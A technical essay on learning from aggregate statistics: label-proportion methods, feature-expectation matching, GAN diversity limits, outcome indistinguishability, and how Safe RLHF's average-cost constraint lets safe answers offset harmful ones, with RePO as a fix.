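Suppose each bag contains k requests drawn independently from the same population. Let p be the share of all requests that the model refuses, which the developer can estimate by averaging over the bags, and let α be the share refused in one bag. The method, EasyLLP, gives every request in that bag the weight

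w = p + k(α − p).

It then estimates the classifier's loss on a request as w times the loss if the true label is "refused", plus (1 − w) times the loss if it is "answered".

When k = 10 and p = 30%, the other nine requests in a bag contain 2.7 refusals on average. If the model refused the remaining request, the bag's share averages 37% and the request's weight averages 0.3 + 10 × 0.07 = 1. If the model answered it, the share averages 27% and the weight averages 0.3 − 10 × 0.03 = 0. The weight therefore equals the true label on average, with refusals labelled 1 and answers labelled 0.

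This calculation is valid only if the other nine requests are unrelated to the tenth. If each bag contained only refused requests or only answered ones, the weights would be 7.3 and −2.7 instead of 1 and 0.

Individual weights are very noisy even when the bags are random. A bag with five refusals gives each of its requests a weight of 2.3, and a bag with two refusals gives −0.7. For a request with a known label, the variance of the weight is (k − 1)p(1 − p), so it grows in proportion to bag size. The standard deviation is 1.4 for bags of ten and 4.6 for bags of 100. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also analysed a simpler version that labels each request "refused" with probability α. Its variance grows with the square of the bag size, so they use the share itself instead.

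Random bags lack the large differences in mixture that made the two-bag example solvable. If the model refuses 30% of requests, the share of refusals in a random bag of 100 typically differs from 30% by only about 4.6 percentage points. These small differences contain all the information, but they arise only by chance, so a factor like geography in the North Carolina example can't distort them.

### How much is a bag worth?

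Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, worked out how much data this kind of learning needs when squared error is the measure of success. Let β be the largest acceptable gap between the learned classifier's error and that of the best classifier available. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows as

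- k/β if the available classifiers include the best possible predictor, and
- k/β² if they do not.

They put the requirement of the 2023 method at k²/β², though that method also works for other measures of error.

Since k/β examples fill 1/β bags, the number of bags needed hardly depends on bag size. In this setting, a random bag of 100 requests is about as useful as one labelled request.

No method can do much better in the worst case. Busa-Fekete and colleagues consider a learner who must choose between two predictors, one of which is correct. If both imply the same overall refusal rate and differ only in which requests they predict the model will refuse, any reliable method needs a number of examples proportional to k/β once the bags are large. The task is easier if the overall rates differ by some amount Δ, because the learner can then choose by counting refusals across all the bags,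 which takes about 1/Δ² examples whatever the bag size.

One training method compares how far the number of refusals in a bag is above or below average with the difference the classifier predicts. A separate term compares the overall rates. In a simulation, the variance of the method's estimate stayed near 0.034 for most bag sizes and reached 0.055 for bags of 256, while EasyLLP's variance grew in proportion to bag size. The new method was also the most accurate at every bag size in tests on images, physics data and census records. The theory covers only squared error, yes/no labels and random bags.

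### Matching the share and getting the answers right

A more obvious approach is to train a classifier until its predicted share matches the known share in each bag. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, prove that this works for random bags if some available classifier makes no mistakes. The proof uses the fact that each mistake changes the predicted number of refusals by one, so a classifier that makes an odd number of mistakes in a bag cannot match its share. If a classifier is wrong about 5% of requests, 44% of random bags of 20 contain an odd number of mistakes, so checking a few bags is usually enough to reveal a mismatch.

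The bags also rule out a classifier that swaps the two labels, which a single overall target of 50% cannot do. Swapping changes a bag's share from α to 1 − α, so the shares match only in bags split exactly in half.

When no available classifier is perfect, choosing the one that best matches the group shares can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose two-thirds of requests are medical and the rest are legal. The model refuses half the medical requests and all the legal ones, so its overall refusal rate is 67%. The learner has to choose between two rules, and the last column gives each rule's expected squared error in predicting the share of requests refused in bags of 100.

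| Rule | Predicted share refused | Wrong about individual requests | Squared error in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses only medical requests | 67% | 67% | 0.007 |
| The model refuses only legal requests | 33% | 33% | 0.113 |

The medical rule predicts the share much better than the legal rule, but it is wrong twice as often. More bags would only make the learner more likely to choose it. Li and colleagues correct this by multiplying the squared error by k, then subtracting k − 1 times the squared difference between the predicted and true overall shares. For bags of 100, this gives 0.67 − 0 = 0.67 for the medical rule and 11.33 − 11 = 0.33 for the legal rule, which are their true error rates.

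Li and colleagues suggest that matching shares often works in practice because large neural networks can come close to making no mistakes. Finding a classifier that accurate may still be hard. They cite a proof that learning even a linear rule from bags is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method always succeeds.

Another approach uses the bag's share as the label for every example in the bag. Javanmard and colleagues compare the resulting "instance-level" loss with the "bag-level" loss, which measures the gap between the share and the average prediction. For squared error, the instance-level loss equals the bag-level loss plus the variance of the predictions within the bag. Suppose a bag contains one refused request and one answered request. The correct predictions, 1 and 0, have a bag-level loss of zero but an instance-level loss of 0.25. If the classifier predicts 0.5 for both requests,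 both losses are zero. The instance-level loss therefore pushes the classifier towards making the same prediction for every example in a bag.

This push can still be useful, because it makes the result less sensitive to noise. Javanmard and colleagues derived the exact trade-off for linear regression with random features and large data sets. Errors are scaled so that predicting zero for everyone has an error of 1. With 20 examples per parameter and bags of ten, the error is σ² with the bag-level loss and about 0.81 + 0.005σ² with the instance-level loss, where σ² is the variance of the noise in individual answers. The instance-level loss does better only if σ² is above 0.82, and even then its error is less than a fifth lower than that of predicting zero for everyone.

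They also trained a neural network on Boston house prices with a mixture of the two losses. The pure bag-level loss worked best for bags of 80, and the pure instance-level loss worked best for bags of 240. Mixtures worked best for bag sizes in between. The data set has only 506 entries, so it can fill at most two bags of 240.

### When the bags are not random

People who live in the same district or visit the same website tend to be alike, so Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*, allow bags to group similar examples. They still assume that an example's label depends only on the example and not on the rest of its bag. This is a more detailed form of the constant-rates assumption, because the same request must have the same chance of refusal in any bag. The assumption would fail in North Carolina for a classifier that knew only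 each voter's race, because the county mattered too.

Matching shares uses only the average prediction in a bag, but the number of refusals also contains information about pairs of requests. Suppose every bag holds one medical and one legal request, and the model refuses exactly one. Then the average refusal rate is 0.5 and the model never refuses both. The table compares three classifiers with these two facts.

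| Predicted chance of refusal: medical, legal | Average | Chance of refusing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three match the average, but the undecided classifier predicts that the model will refuse both requests in a quarter of the bags, so checking pairs rules it out. In general, if a bag has m requests and r refusals, r(r − 1) of its m(m − 1) ordered pairs consist of two refused requests. Moment matching trains the classifier to predict this proportion as well as the share of refusals, and higher orders do the same for groups of three or more. Using the exact probability of each bag's label counts would be too slow, because the fastest known method takes more than 10¹⁶ steps per bag for bags of 64 and ten classes.

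Ma and colleagues prove that adding an order either shrinks the set of best-fitting classifiers or leaves it unchanged, and that the best possible classifier always stays in the set if the network can represent it. The set may still contain more than one classifier. For example, the bags in the table don't distinguish a model that refuses medical requests from one that refuses legal requests, because both refuse the same number of requests in every bag. To tell them apart, the developer would need a bag with a different mixture, such as two medical requests.

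The researchers tested the method on three collections of images. They formed the bags at random, by clustering similar images, or by starting from a set of label shares. The table gives the percentage of individual test images each classifier labelled correctly, averaged over bag sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 128. The first number in each pair is for matching shares alone and the second is for moment matching.

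| Images | Random | Clustered | Shares first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 79.7, 84.2 | 86.0, 87.7 | 72.0, 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 52.4, 55.2 | 60.4, 61.2 | 49.4, 51.1 |
| miniImageNet | 42.3, 44.7 | 49.0, 50.2 | 39.8, 43.7 |

Moment matching had the best average of the eleven methods in all nine settings, although others sometimes did better with the largest bags. It was more accurate with clustered bags than with random ones, probably because a bag dominated by one class gives more information about its members. Bag size usually mattered more than whether the bags were clustered or random. On CIFAR-10 with random bags, moment matching's accuracy fell from 94.0% with bags of 16 to 66.7% with bags of 128.

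EasyLLP averaged 29.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random bags and 10.9% with clustered ones, where guessing would give about 10%. Clustering breaks EasyLLP's central assumption, but the poor result on random bags must have another cause. Ma and colleagues point to the estimated loss, which can become negative and favour extreme predictions. On clustered bags, the network ended up giving every image the same label.

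The most realistic test used photographs of 13 types of blood cell, grouped mainly by patient. Because some types are rare, the researchers focused on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts every type equally. Matching shares scored 29.1. Moment matching scored 51.8 with groups of up to three cells, 66.4 with up to five and 69.8 with up to eight. For every method, the researchers picked the point in each training run that scored best on the labelled test cells. A developer with only group-level data could not do this and would probably get lower scores.

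Ma and colleagues do not prove that their method finds the correct classifier, even with unlimited data. They expect such a proof to be difficult for real bags. In their blood cell example, cells from one patient may share unmeasured effects of that patient's physiology, so the cells' labels can depend on one another in ways that are not visible in the photographs.

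## Which different behaviours look the same to a finite set of statistics?

If each bag contains one medical and one legal request, as in the earlier example, the refusal rate per bag cannot distinguish a model that refuses all the medical requests from one that refuses all the legal ones, because both refuse half of every bag. A developer who only needs half of all requests refused can accept either model. If the developer needs the medical requests refused and the legal ones answered, the first model is always right and the second is always wrong.

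### When matching the averages is enough

Let v(x) be the value of an output x to the developer, and suppose it is a weighted sum of the measured features:

v(x) = w₁h₁(x) + … + w_k h_k(x).

If an answer's value is a weighted sum of its features, with weights w₁, …, w_k, then two models that agree to within ε on the average of every feature differ in average value by at most (|w₁| + … + |w_k|) · ε. Suppose a developer gives an answer 3 points for citing a source and takes away 2 for an insult. If two models' citation rates and insult rates each differ by at most one percentage point, their average scores differ by at most 0.05, however different their answers are. To use this bound, the developer only needs an upper limit on |w₁| + … + |w_k|, not the individual weights.

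Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to teach a program by demonstration. Their example is highway driving. A good driver balances speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else, but can't say how much each should count. Abbeel and Ng assume that some set of weights describes the driver's aims, and they measure the features instead of asking for the weights. For a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the feature expectations are

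μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where φ(s_t) lists the features of the situation at time t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later moments count for less. The policy's total reward is w · μ(π). If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, any policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's also earns a reward within ε of the expert's.

Their algorithm finds such a policy by alternating between two steps. It finds the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of every policy found so far, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when the expert's lead is at most ε. Some mixture of the policies, with one picked at random at the start of each trip, then matches the expert.

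The weights from the last round may be quite unlike the expert's, but the guarantee still holds. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets them as a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's attempts, while the learner searches for behaviour that the classifier will label as the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations needed. With five features, γ = 0.99 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible reward, about 5,300 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence.

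### What happens outside the span

The guarantee covers only weighted sums of the features, plus a constant. Suppose the expert always stays 30 metres behind the car in front. A mixture that follows at 5 metres on half its trips and 55 metres on the rest has the same average distance. If each extra metre adds the same value at every distance, the mixture is as good as the expert. If 5 metres is dangerous, the value isn't a weighted sum of the features, and the developer needs another feature, such as the share of time spent closer than 10 metres.

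When the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder, Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest size of the remainder. For a generative model that produces one output at a time, linear programming gives the exact worst case. Among all pairs of models with equal feature averages, the largest difference in average value is

2 · min max |v(x) − c − w₁h₁(x) − … − w_k h_k(x)|,

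where the maximum is over outputs x and the minimum is over the constant c and the weights. In other words, it is twice the error of the best approximation to v that the features allow.

Suppose a developer wants biographies of women scientists but only requires that half of all biographies be about women and half be about scientists. A model that writes equally often about women scientists and male athletes meets both constraints, and so does one that writes equally often about women athletes and male scientists. The share of women scientists is 50% in the first model and 0% in the second. To see why the gap can be this large, score each biography 1 if it is about a woman scientist and 0 otherwise. The best approximation of that score from the two constrained attributes adds ½ for a woman and ½ for a scientist, then subtracts ¼. It is off by ¼ for all four kinds of biography, so the share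 of women scientists can differ by up to twice that, or 50 percentage points, between two models with the same averages.

### Three bits

Adding the share of women scientists as a third constraint solves that problem, but a similar one arises with combinations of three properties. For example, there are two distributions over three bits that match on every single bit and every pair. In the first, all eight combinations are equally likely. In the second, the sum of the bits is always even, so only 000, 011, 101 and 110 occur, each a quarter of the time. In both distributions, each bit is 1 half the time, and both bits in any pair are 1 a quarter of the time. But all three bits are 1 an eighth of the time in the first distribution and never in the second.

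Suppose two of the bits describe a request to a language model and the third records whether the model refuses it. The table gives three models' refusal rates for four equally common kinds of request.

| Medical question? | User under 18? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 0% | 100% |

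Model A refuses at random. Model B refuses when exactly one of the two flags (medical question, request from a minor) is present, which is the even-sum distribution. Model C refuses when both or neither are present. All three refuse half of the requests in each category, whether medical or non-medical, from minors or from adults. A developer who checks each flag separately finds no difference between B and C, although they disagree about every request.

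Choosing the closest model to the base model doesn't help. If A is the base model and the developer sets targets by measuring B's single and pairwise rates, A already meets them all. The exponential tilt's coefficients are therefore zero, so the selected model is A.

The same kinds of pairwise rates that cannot separate A, B and C can completely determine some rules that depend on two flags. Suppose a model refuses all medical questions from minors and nothing else, and these make up a quarter of all requests. Its overall refusal rate is then a quarter, and every request it refuses is medical and comes from a minor. Only a quarter of requests fit that description, so any model with these rates must refuse exactly those requests.

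Parity rules are the worst case. If a model refuses whenever an odd number of 20 independent flags is present, its refusal rate is 50% for every combination of 19 or fewer flags. Only a check that uses all 20 flags together can therefore detect the rule, and 20 flags have more than a million combinations.

### A few outputs can match many averages

A model with very little variety can also match a more varied model on every measured average. Carathéodory's theorem implies that if a list of k averages is achievable, some distribution over at most k + 1 outputs achieves it. This is why two biographies were enough to meet the single constraint on the share of women. Meeting the 99 constraints that Smith and colleagues placed on protein models takes no more than 100 proteins.

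One response is to let a neural network choose the features. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator's samples have to pass as real data to a discriminator like the one in the pendulum experiment. The discriminator can be any network of a given design, so the generator has to match infinitely many averages. The largest difference that any permitted function f can find between distributions P and Q is

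d(P, Q) = max |E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)]|.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) says that the test class, the set of permitted functions, determines the "resolution" of the comparison. The distance between P and Q may be small because they are alike or because the test class is too weak to tell them apart.

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that neural network discriminators with p parameters cannot tell a distribution, to within ε, from one spread over roughly p/ε² samples drawn from it, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 100 million images, and the real distribution might contain vastly more.

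The proof has three steps.

1. Take one fixed discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1, and draw m samples from the real distribution. The chance that its average on the samples differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²).
2. There are infinitely many discriminators, but a tiny change in the parameters barely changes the output. A finite list of about (C/ε)^p discriminators therefore comes close to representing all of them, where C depends on how sensitive the network is to its parameters.
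3. The chance that any discriminator on the list finds a difference is at most the length of the list times the chance in the first step. This becomes very small once m is somewhat larger than p · ln(C/ε)/ε².

A generator that produces only those m samples therefore passes every test in the class. Giving the discriminator more real images doesn't help it detect this, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

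A much larger test class creates the opposite problem. Arora and colleagues considered the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In high dimensions, two moderately sized sets of samples from the same bell-shaped distribution are far apart by this measure, so a developer who compared samples could reject a perfect generator.

### Counting duplicates

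The theorem shows that a generator with little variety can pass, but not that training produces one. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) used the birthday paradox to test for this problem in the image generators of the time. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, if a batch of s generated images has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator can probably produce only about s² different images. To find duplicates, Arora and Zhang had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs by eye.

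Two GANs trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs produced duplicates in batches of about 400, which suggests at most 160,000 distinct faces. A third, ALI, needed batches of about 1,000, which suggests about a million. For a GAN trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, the batch size ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. A batch size of 50 implies only about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the data set. The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised their data.

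Arora and Zhang also varied the size of the discriminator, in what they call a crude first test. The estimated number of faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory suggested it might.

The test can underestimate variety. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time will probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if it can produce billions of others, although repeating an image that often would itself be a fault. The test also needs sharp images. For bedrooms, about 5% of the output was corrupted pictures with the same noise pattern. These formed the most similar pairs, and the remaining pairs didn't look alike.

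### Fewer candidates instead of more tests

A test class only has to separate pairs of distributions that the generator can produce, not every possible pair. In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) used this to restore the guarantee for several kinds of generator, by designing a discriminator class for each.

Their result for exponential families applies directly to aggregate constraints. If every candidate is an exponential tilt of the same base model using the same features, weighted sums of those features are a sufficient test class. Suppose the variance of every such sum, with weights of total length 1, stays between γ and β across the candidates. Then for any two candidates p and q,

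D(p‖q) ≤ (β/γ²) · (distance between their feature averages)².

For tilts in which between 25% and 75% of biographies are about women, the variance of that statistic lies between 0.1875 and 0.25. A tilt that misses the target share by one percentage point is then at most 0.0007 nats from the tilt that meets it, so among these tilts, nearly matching the average means nearly matching the whole distribution.

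But a trained network is rarely an exact tilt, as the cats and dogs from Smith and colleagues' calibrated wildlife model showed. In the three-bit example, A is the only tilt of the uniform distribution with the required single and pairwise rates, but B and C remain possible for a network that isn't restricted to tilts.

Bai and colleagues also designed discriminators for some neural generators, including invertible networks, whose random input can be recovered from their output. They had to restrict the generators because an arbitrary network can imitate randomness too well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) made this limit precise in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. Under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, some small generators produce distributions that are far from the target, yet no polynomial-size discriminator whose output changes smoothly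 with its input can tell them apart from the target.

Bai and colleagues suspect that the failures of real GANs come more from poor training than from weak discriminators. They point out that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a finished GAN's images from real ones, so training had not matched the averages. In their tests on two-dimensional curves, the distance measured by an ordinary neural network followed the Wasserstein distance closely. Those curves are much simpler than photographs, so the cause of the duplicate faces remains uncertain.

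### Language models and tests of bounded size

Language models usually learn by predicting the next token rather than by competing with a discriminator, but this training can still produce a model that passes tests nobody has written down. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves this for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Minimising the ordinary next-token loss gives a model that passes every test, up to a chosen size, that uses a prompt and the next k tokens to distinguish the model's continuation from the real one.

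The proof uses an exponential tilt. Suppose a test outputs 1 more often on the model's text than on real text, by a margin α. In suitably spaced blocks of k tokens, multiply the model's probability of each continuation for which the test outputs 1 by e^(−α), then rescale. This reduces the KL divergence from real text to the model by at least α²n/(4k), where n is the length of the document. A slightly larger network can carry out this correction, so if training one hardly lowers the loss, no test of the chosen size can distinguish the model's text from real text by a large margin.

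The model's size grows with the cube of k and in proportion to the size of the tests, but not with the length of the document. The bound on computing time grows exponentially with k. Checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. For example, a small program can check a factorisation by multiplying two numbers, but no known efficient method finds the factors of very large numbers. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss. Because the training data are individual texts, the result shows which statistics a well-trained model will match, but not that those statistics could replace the texts.

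### Passing every test in a class

Many predictions concern events that happen only once, such as whether a particular patient will survive for five years. Nobody can observe the patient's true probability of survival, only the outcome. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, therefore judge a predictor by whether its probabilities could plausibly have produced the outcomes. Tests receive patients' files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the predictions. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a given class, the rates at which the test labels the two kinds of outcome "real" differ by at most ε.

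The difficulty depends on what the board can see. In the table, s is the size of each test, q is the number of queries a test can make to the predictor, and d is the number of bits describing a patient. O(…) leaves out constant factors.

| Level | What the board sees | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Patients and outcomes | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for each of those patients | O(s/ε²) |
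| Oracle access | Also the predictions for any other patients it asks about | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | Also the program that makes the predictions | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The first level of outcome indistinguishability is essentially equivalent to multi-accuracy, which requires the average prediction to be right in every group from a chosen collection. The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires that within every group, about 90% of the patients given a 90% chance of survival survive, and likewise for every other prediction. Suppose a predictor gives 50 patients in a group of 100 a 90% chance of survival and the other 50 a 10% chance. If half of each set survive, the average prediction of 50% is correct, but the predictor is badly calibrated.

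The two conditions also require different data. Multi-accuracy is a list of aggregate constraints, and a published survival rate for each group supplies the targets. Multicalibration divides each group according to the predictions, and these divisions change during training, so a developer with only the published rates can't check whether a model satisfies it.

Dwork and colleagues build a predictor by repeatedly finding a test that separates real outcomes from simulated ones and adjusting the predictions to remove the difference. Each correction reduces the average squared distance from the true probabilities by about ε², so the process ends after roughly 1/ε² rounds. At the first two levels, each round adds about as much computation as one test. At the oracle level, a test may query the current predictor q times, so the next predictor may have to contain q copies of the current one. With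 ε = 0.1 and only two queries per test, a hundred rounds of doubling would multiply the predictor's size by about 10³⁰.

Even a cleverer construction would probably need a lot of computation at the top two levels. Dwork and colleagues describe a chain of problems, each somewhat harder than the one before. One test checks the predictor's answers to the easiest problem. The next test uses those answers to check the predictor's answers to a harder problem, and so on. The last problem may be far too hard for any of the tests to solve alone, yet the predictor has to solve it to pass. The argument assumes that a well-studied counting problem on networks can't be solved much faster than by known methods.

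An auditor who can query a predictor can run much stronger tests than one with the same computing power who sees only past predictions. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software, such as that used in American courts, should at least be able to query it.

Predictions can pass every efficient test and still be wrong. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient calculation can tell which are which. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival passes every efficient test, although each prediction is off by 50 percentage points. In the refusal example, if the real model is B, predicting a 50% chance of refusal for every request passes any test that uses one flag at a time but fails a test that uses both.

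### Choosing tests by their use

If the predictions will guide decisions, the developer can choose tests that cover the consequences of those decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of carrying an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, so it is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Someone else may use the same forecast to plan a party, with different losses.

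*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, by Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), shows how to serve many such users with one predictor. It defines a test for each pair of a user's loss function and a competing decision rule, which compares the loss from following the rule with the loss from acting on the forecast. In a world simulated from the forecast's own probabilities, acting on the forecast is always at least as good. If the tests have about the same averages in the real world, acting on the forecast is nearly as good there too. This extends the weighted-sum guarantee, because the features now include the users' losses and matching their averages is enough. For a common family of loss functions, ordinary calibration and multi-accuracy are together sufficient and take much less computation than full multicalibration.

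Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Gopalan and Hu note that a forecaster who predicts the long-run average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. They also find no measure of approximate calibration that has all the properties researchers want: useful guarantees, efficient measurement, stability under small changes, and an extension beyond yes/no outcomes.

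The most common measure, expected calibration error, is especially unstable. It averages the gap between each predicted probability and how often the event happens in the cases given that prediction. If half of all days are wet, predicting 50% every day gives an error of zero. Predicting 50.001% on the wet days and 49.999% on the dry ones gives an error of almost 0.5, although each forecast has changed by only 0.001 percentage points and the forecasts now separate wet days from dry ones perfectly.

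Two papers from 2026 bring indistinguishability closer to generative modelling. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) studies models that generate labels a given class of observers can't tell from real ones, and defines success as multi-accuracy. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the approach from yes/no outcomes to categories, numbers and lists of numbers. Its method forecasts outcomes one at a time, seeing each before forecasting the next, and its guarantee holds however the outcomes arise. For text, the tests can be weighted sums of features that a fixed network computes from the preceding tokens. If the weight and feature vectors each have length at most 1, the average error after a million tokens is at most 0.4 percentage points.

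In one example, Farina and Perdomo's method forecasts rainfall in all 50 American states each day. Over time, it gives the right average for each state and the right relationship between each pair of states, as judged by tests that are linear in the weather measurements. Yet each day's forecast contains only 51 possible patterns of rain across the country, and Farina and Perdomo do not claim that the forecasts are close to the true distribution. The tests check states only singly and in pairs, so they do not guarantee the right chance of heavy rain in three particular states on the same day.

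## Why can the average be safe when individual responses are not?

Matching averages is enough when an output's value is a weighted sum of the measured features, but harm often doesn't add up that way. A chatbot that gives nine users very cautious answers and tells the tenth how to make a poison is not safe, but it can satisfy a limit on the average harm of its answers.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers with higher rewards. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harm. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model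 R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The cost should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

Safe RLHF therefore depends on a lot of per-example supervision. Only the constraint on the language model is aggregate.

Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a pointwise constraint, with C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they replaced it with a constraint on the average:

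maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where the developer chooses d to make the limit stricter or looser. They used a primal-dual method, in which the model is rewarded with R − λC and the multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's test responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. People also found the final model more helpful. The researchers tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, but none balanced the two aims as well as the changing multiplier. The average-cost constraint remains a standard starting point, and *Robust General Utility for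 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to test a new training algorithm.

### How safe responses make room for harmful ones

Suppose a model gives ten responses. Nine have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +5. The average is (−9 + 5)/10 = −0.4, which is below a limit of zero.

With these two costs, up to one response in six can be harmful before the average rises above zero. If training makes the safe responses more cautious and lowers their cost to −3, up to three in eight can be harmful. Extra caution on harmless questions therefore allows a larger share of harmful answers.

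The mathematics of the best solution shows why training may leave the harmful response alone. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive this solution for Safe RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β. It is an exponential tilt:

p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) exp([R(x, y) − λC(x, y)]/β).

The same penalty weight, λ, applies to every prompt. Lowering a response's cost by one point is worth λ points of reward, whether the cost falls from 5 to 4 or from −1 to −2. If λ is 0.5, a harmful response with a cost of 5 gets the same multiplier as a harmless one with a cost of −1 when the harmful response's reward is three points higher. If the average cost would be below the limit even without a penalty, λ is zero and the cost has no effect.

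Dai and colleagues see the falling multiplier as an advantage because it keeps the model from becoming needlessly cautious. But the multiplier responds to the average, so it can fall even when many individual responses are still harmful.

### Safety compensation in practice

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They chose three sets of training prompts, on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, near or below zero. In the set with an average below zero, nearly half of the responses were still unsafe according to the cost model. Safe RLHF did not make the model safer on that set, because the average already met the constraint. In the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a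 few under their own method, RePO.

RePO replaces each cost with the excess cost, max(C, 0), and requires its average to be zero. Because the excess cost is never negative, this is equivalent to the pointwise constraint that Dai and colleagues started with. For the ten responses, the average excess cost is 0.5, however low the costs of the nine safe responses are.

During RePO training, safe responses affect the model only through their reward, while unsafe ones also carry a penalty. The penalty's weight can rise but never fall, and Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control. In practice, RePO therefore strongly discourages unsafe responses but does not forbid them.

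RePO was tested on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta. The table gives the average cost and the share of safe responses according to the cost model. The last column gives the share that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged safe on a different and mostly harder set of prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
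| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca results are the clearest evidence of compensation. Safe RLHF brought the average far below zero, yet 9.4% of the responses were unsafe. RePO's average was only slightly lower, but less than half as many of its responses were unsafe. The Llama results are harder to interpret because RePO also lowered the average much further than Safe RLHF did, and Peng and colleagues trained the RePO model with a learning rate two and a half times as high.

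The stricter penalty did not make the models less helpful. Reward model scores for helpfulness rose slightly with RePO and fell slightly with Safe RLHF. But the first two columns of results come from the same cost model that guided the training, and GPT-4o still classified more than a quarter of RePO's responses as unsafe.

### Which constraints detect the harmful response?

Other researchers have changed the constraint in different ways. The table applies several versions to the ten responses. The confidence limit assumes a test of 4,000 responses in the same proportions.

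| Constraint | Value | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | −0.4 | Yes |
| Fixed penalty if the average exceeds 0 | −0.4 | Yes |
| 90% upper confidence limit on the average at most 0 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Average excess cost of 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Failure rate at most 1% | 10% | No |
| Average cost of the worst tenth at most 0 | 5 | No |

### Counting failures

If the cost is 1 when something bad happens and 0 otherwise, the average is a failure rate. A safe response can't score below zero, so it can't offset an unsafe one. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) uses such costs to train video game characters, so that designers can request a behaviour directly, such as staying out of lava 99% of the time, without first finding out what range of costs is normal.

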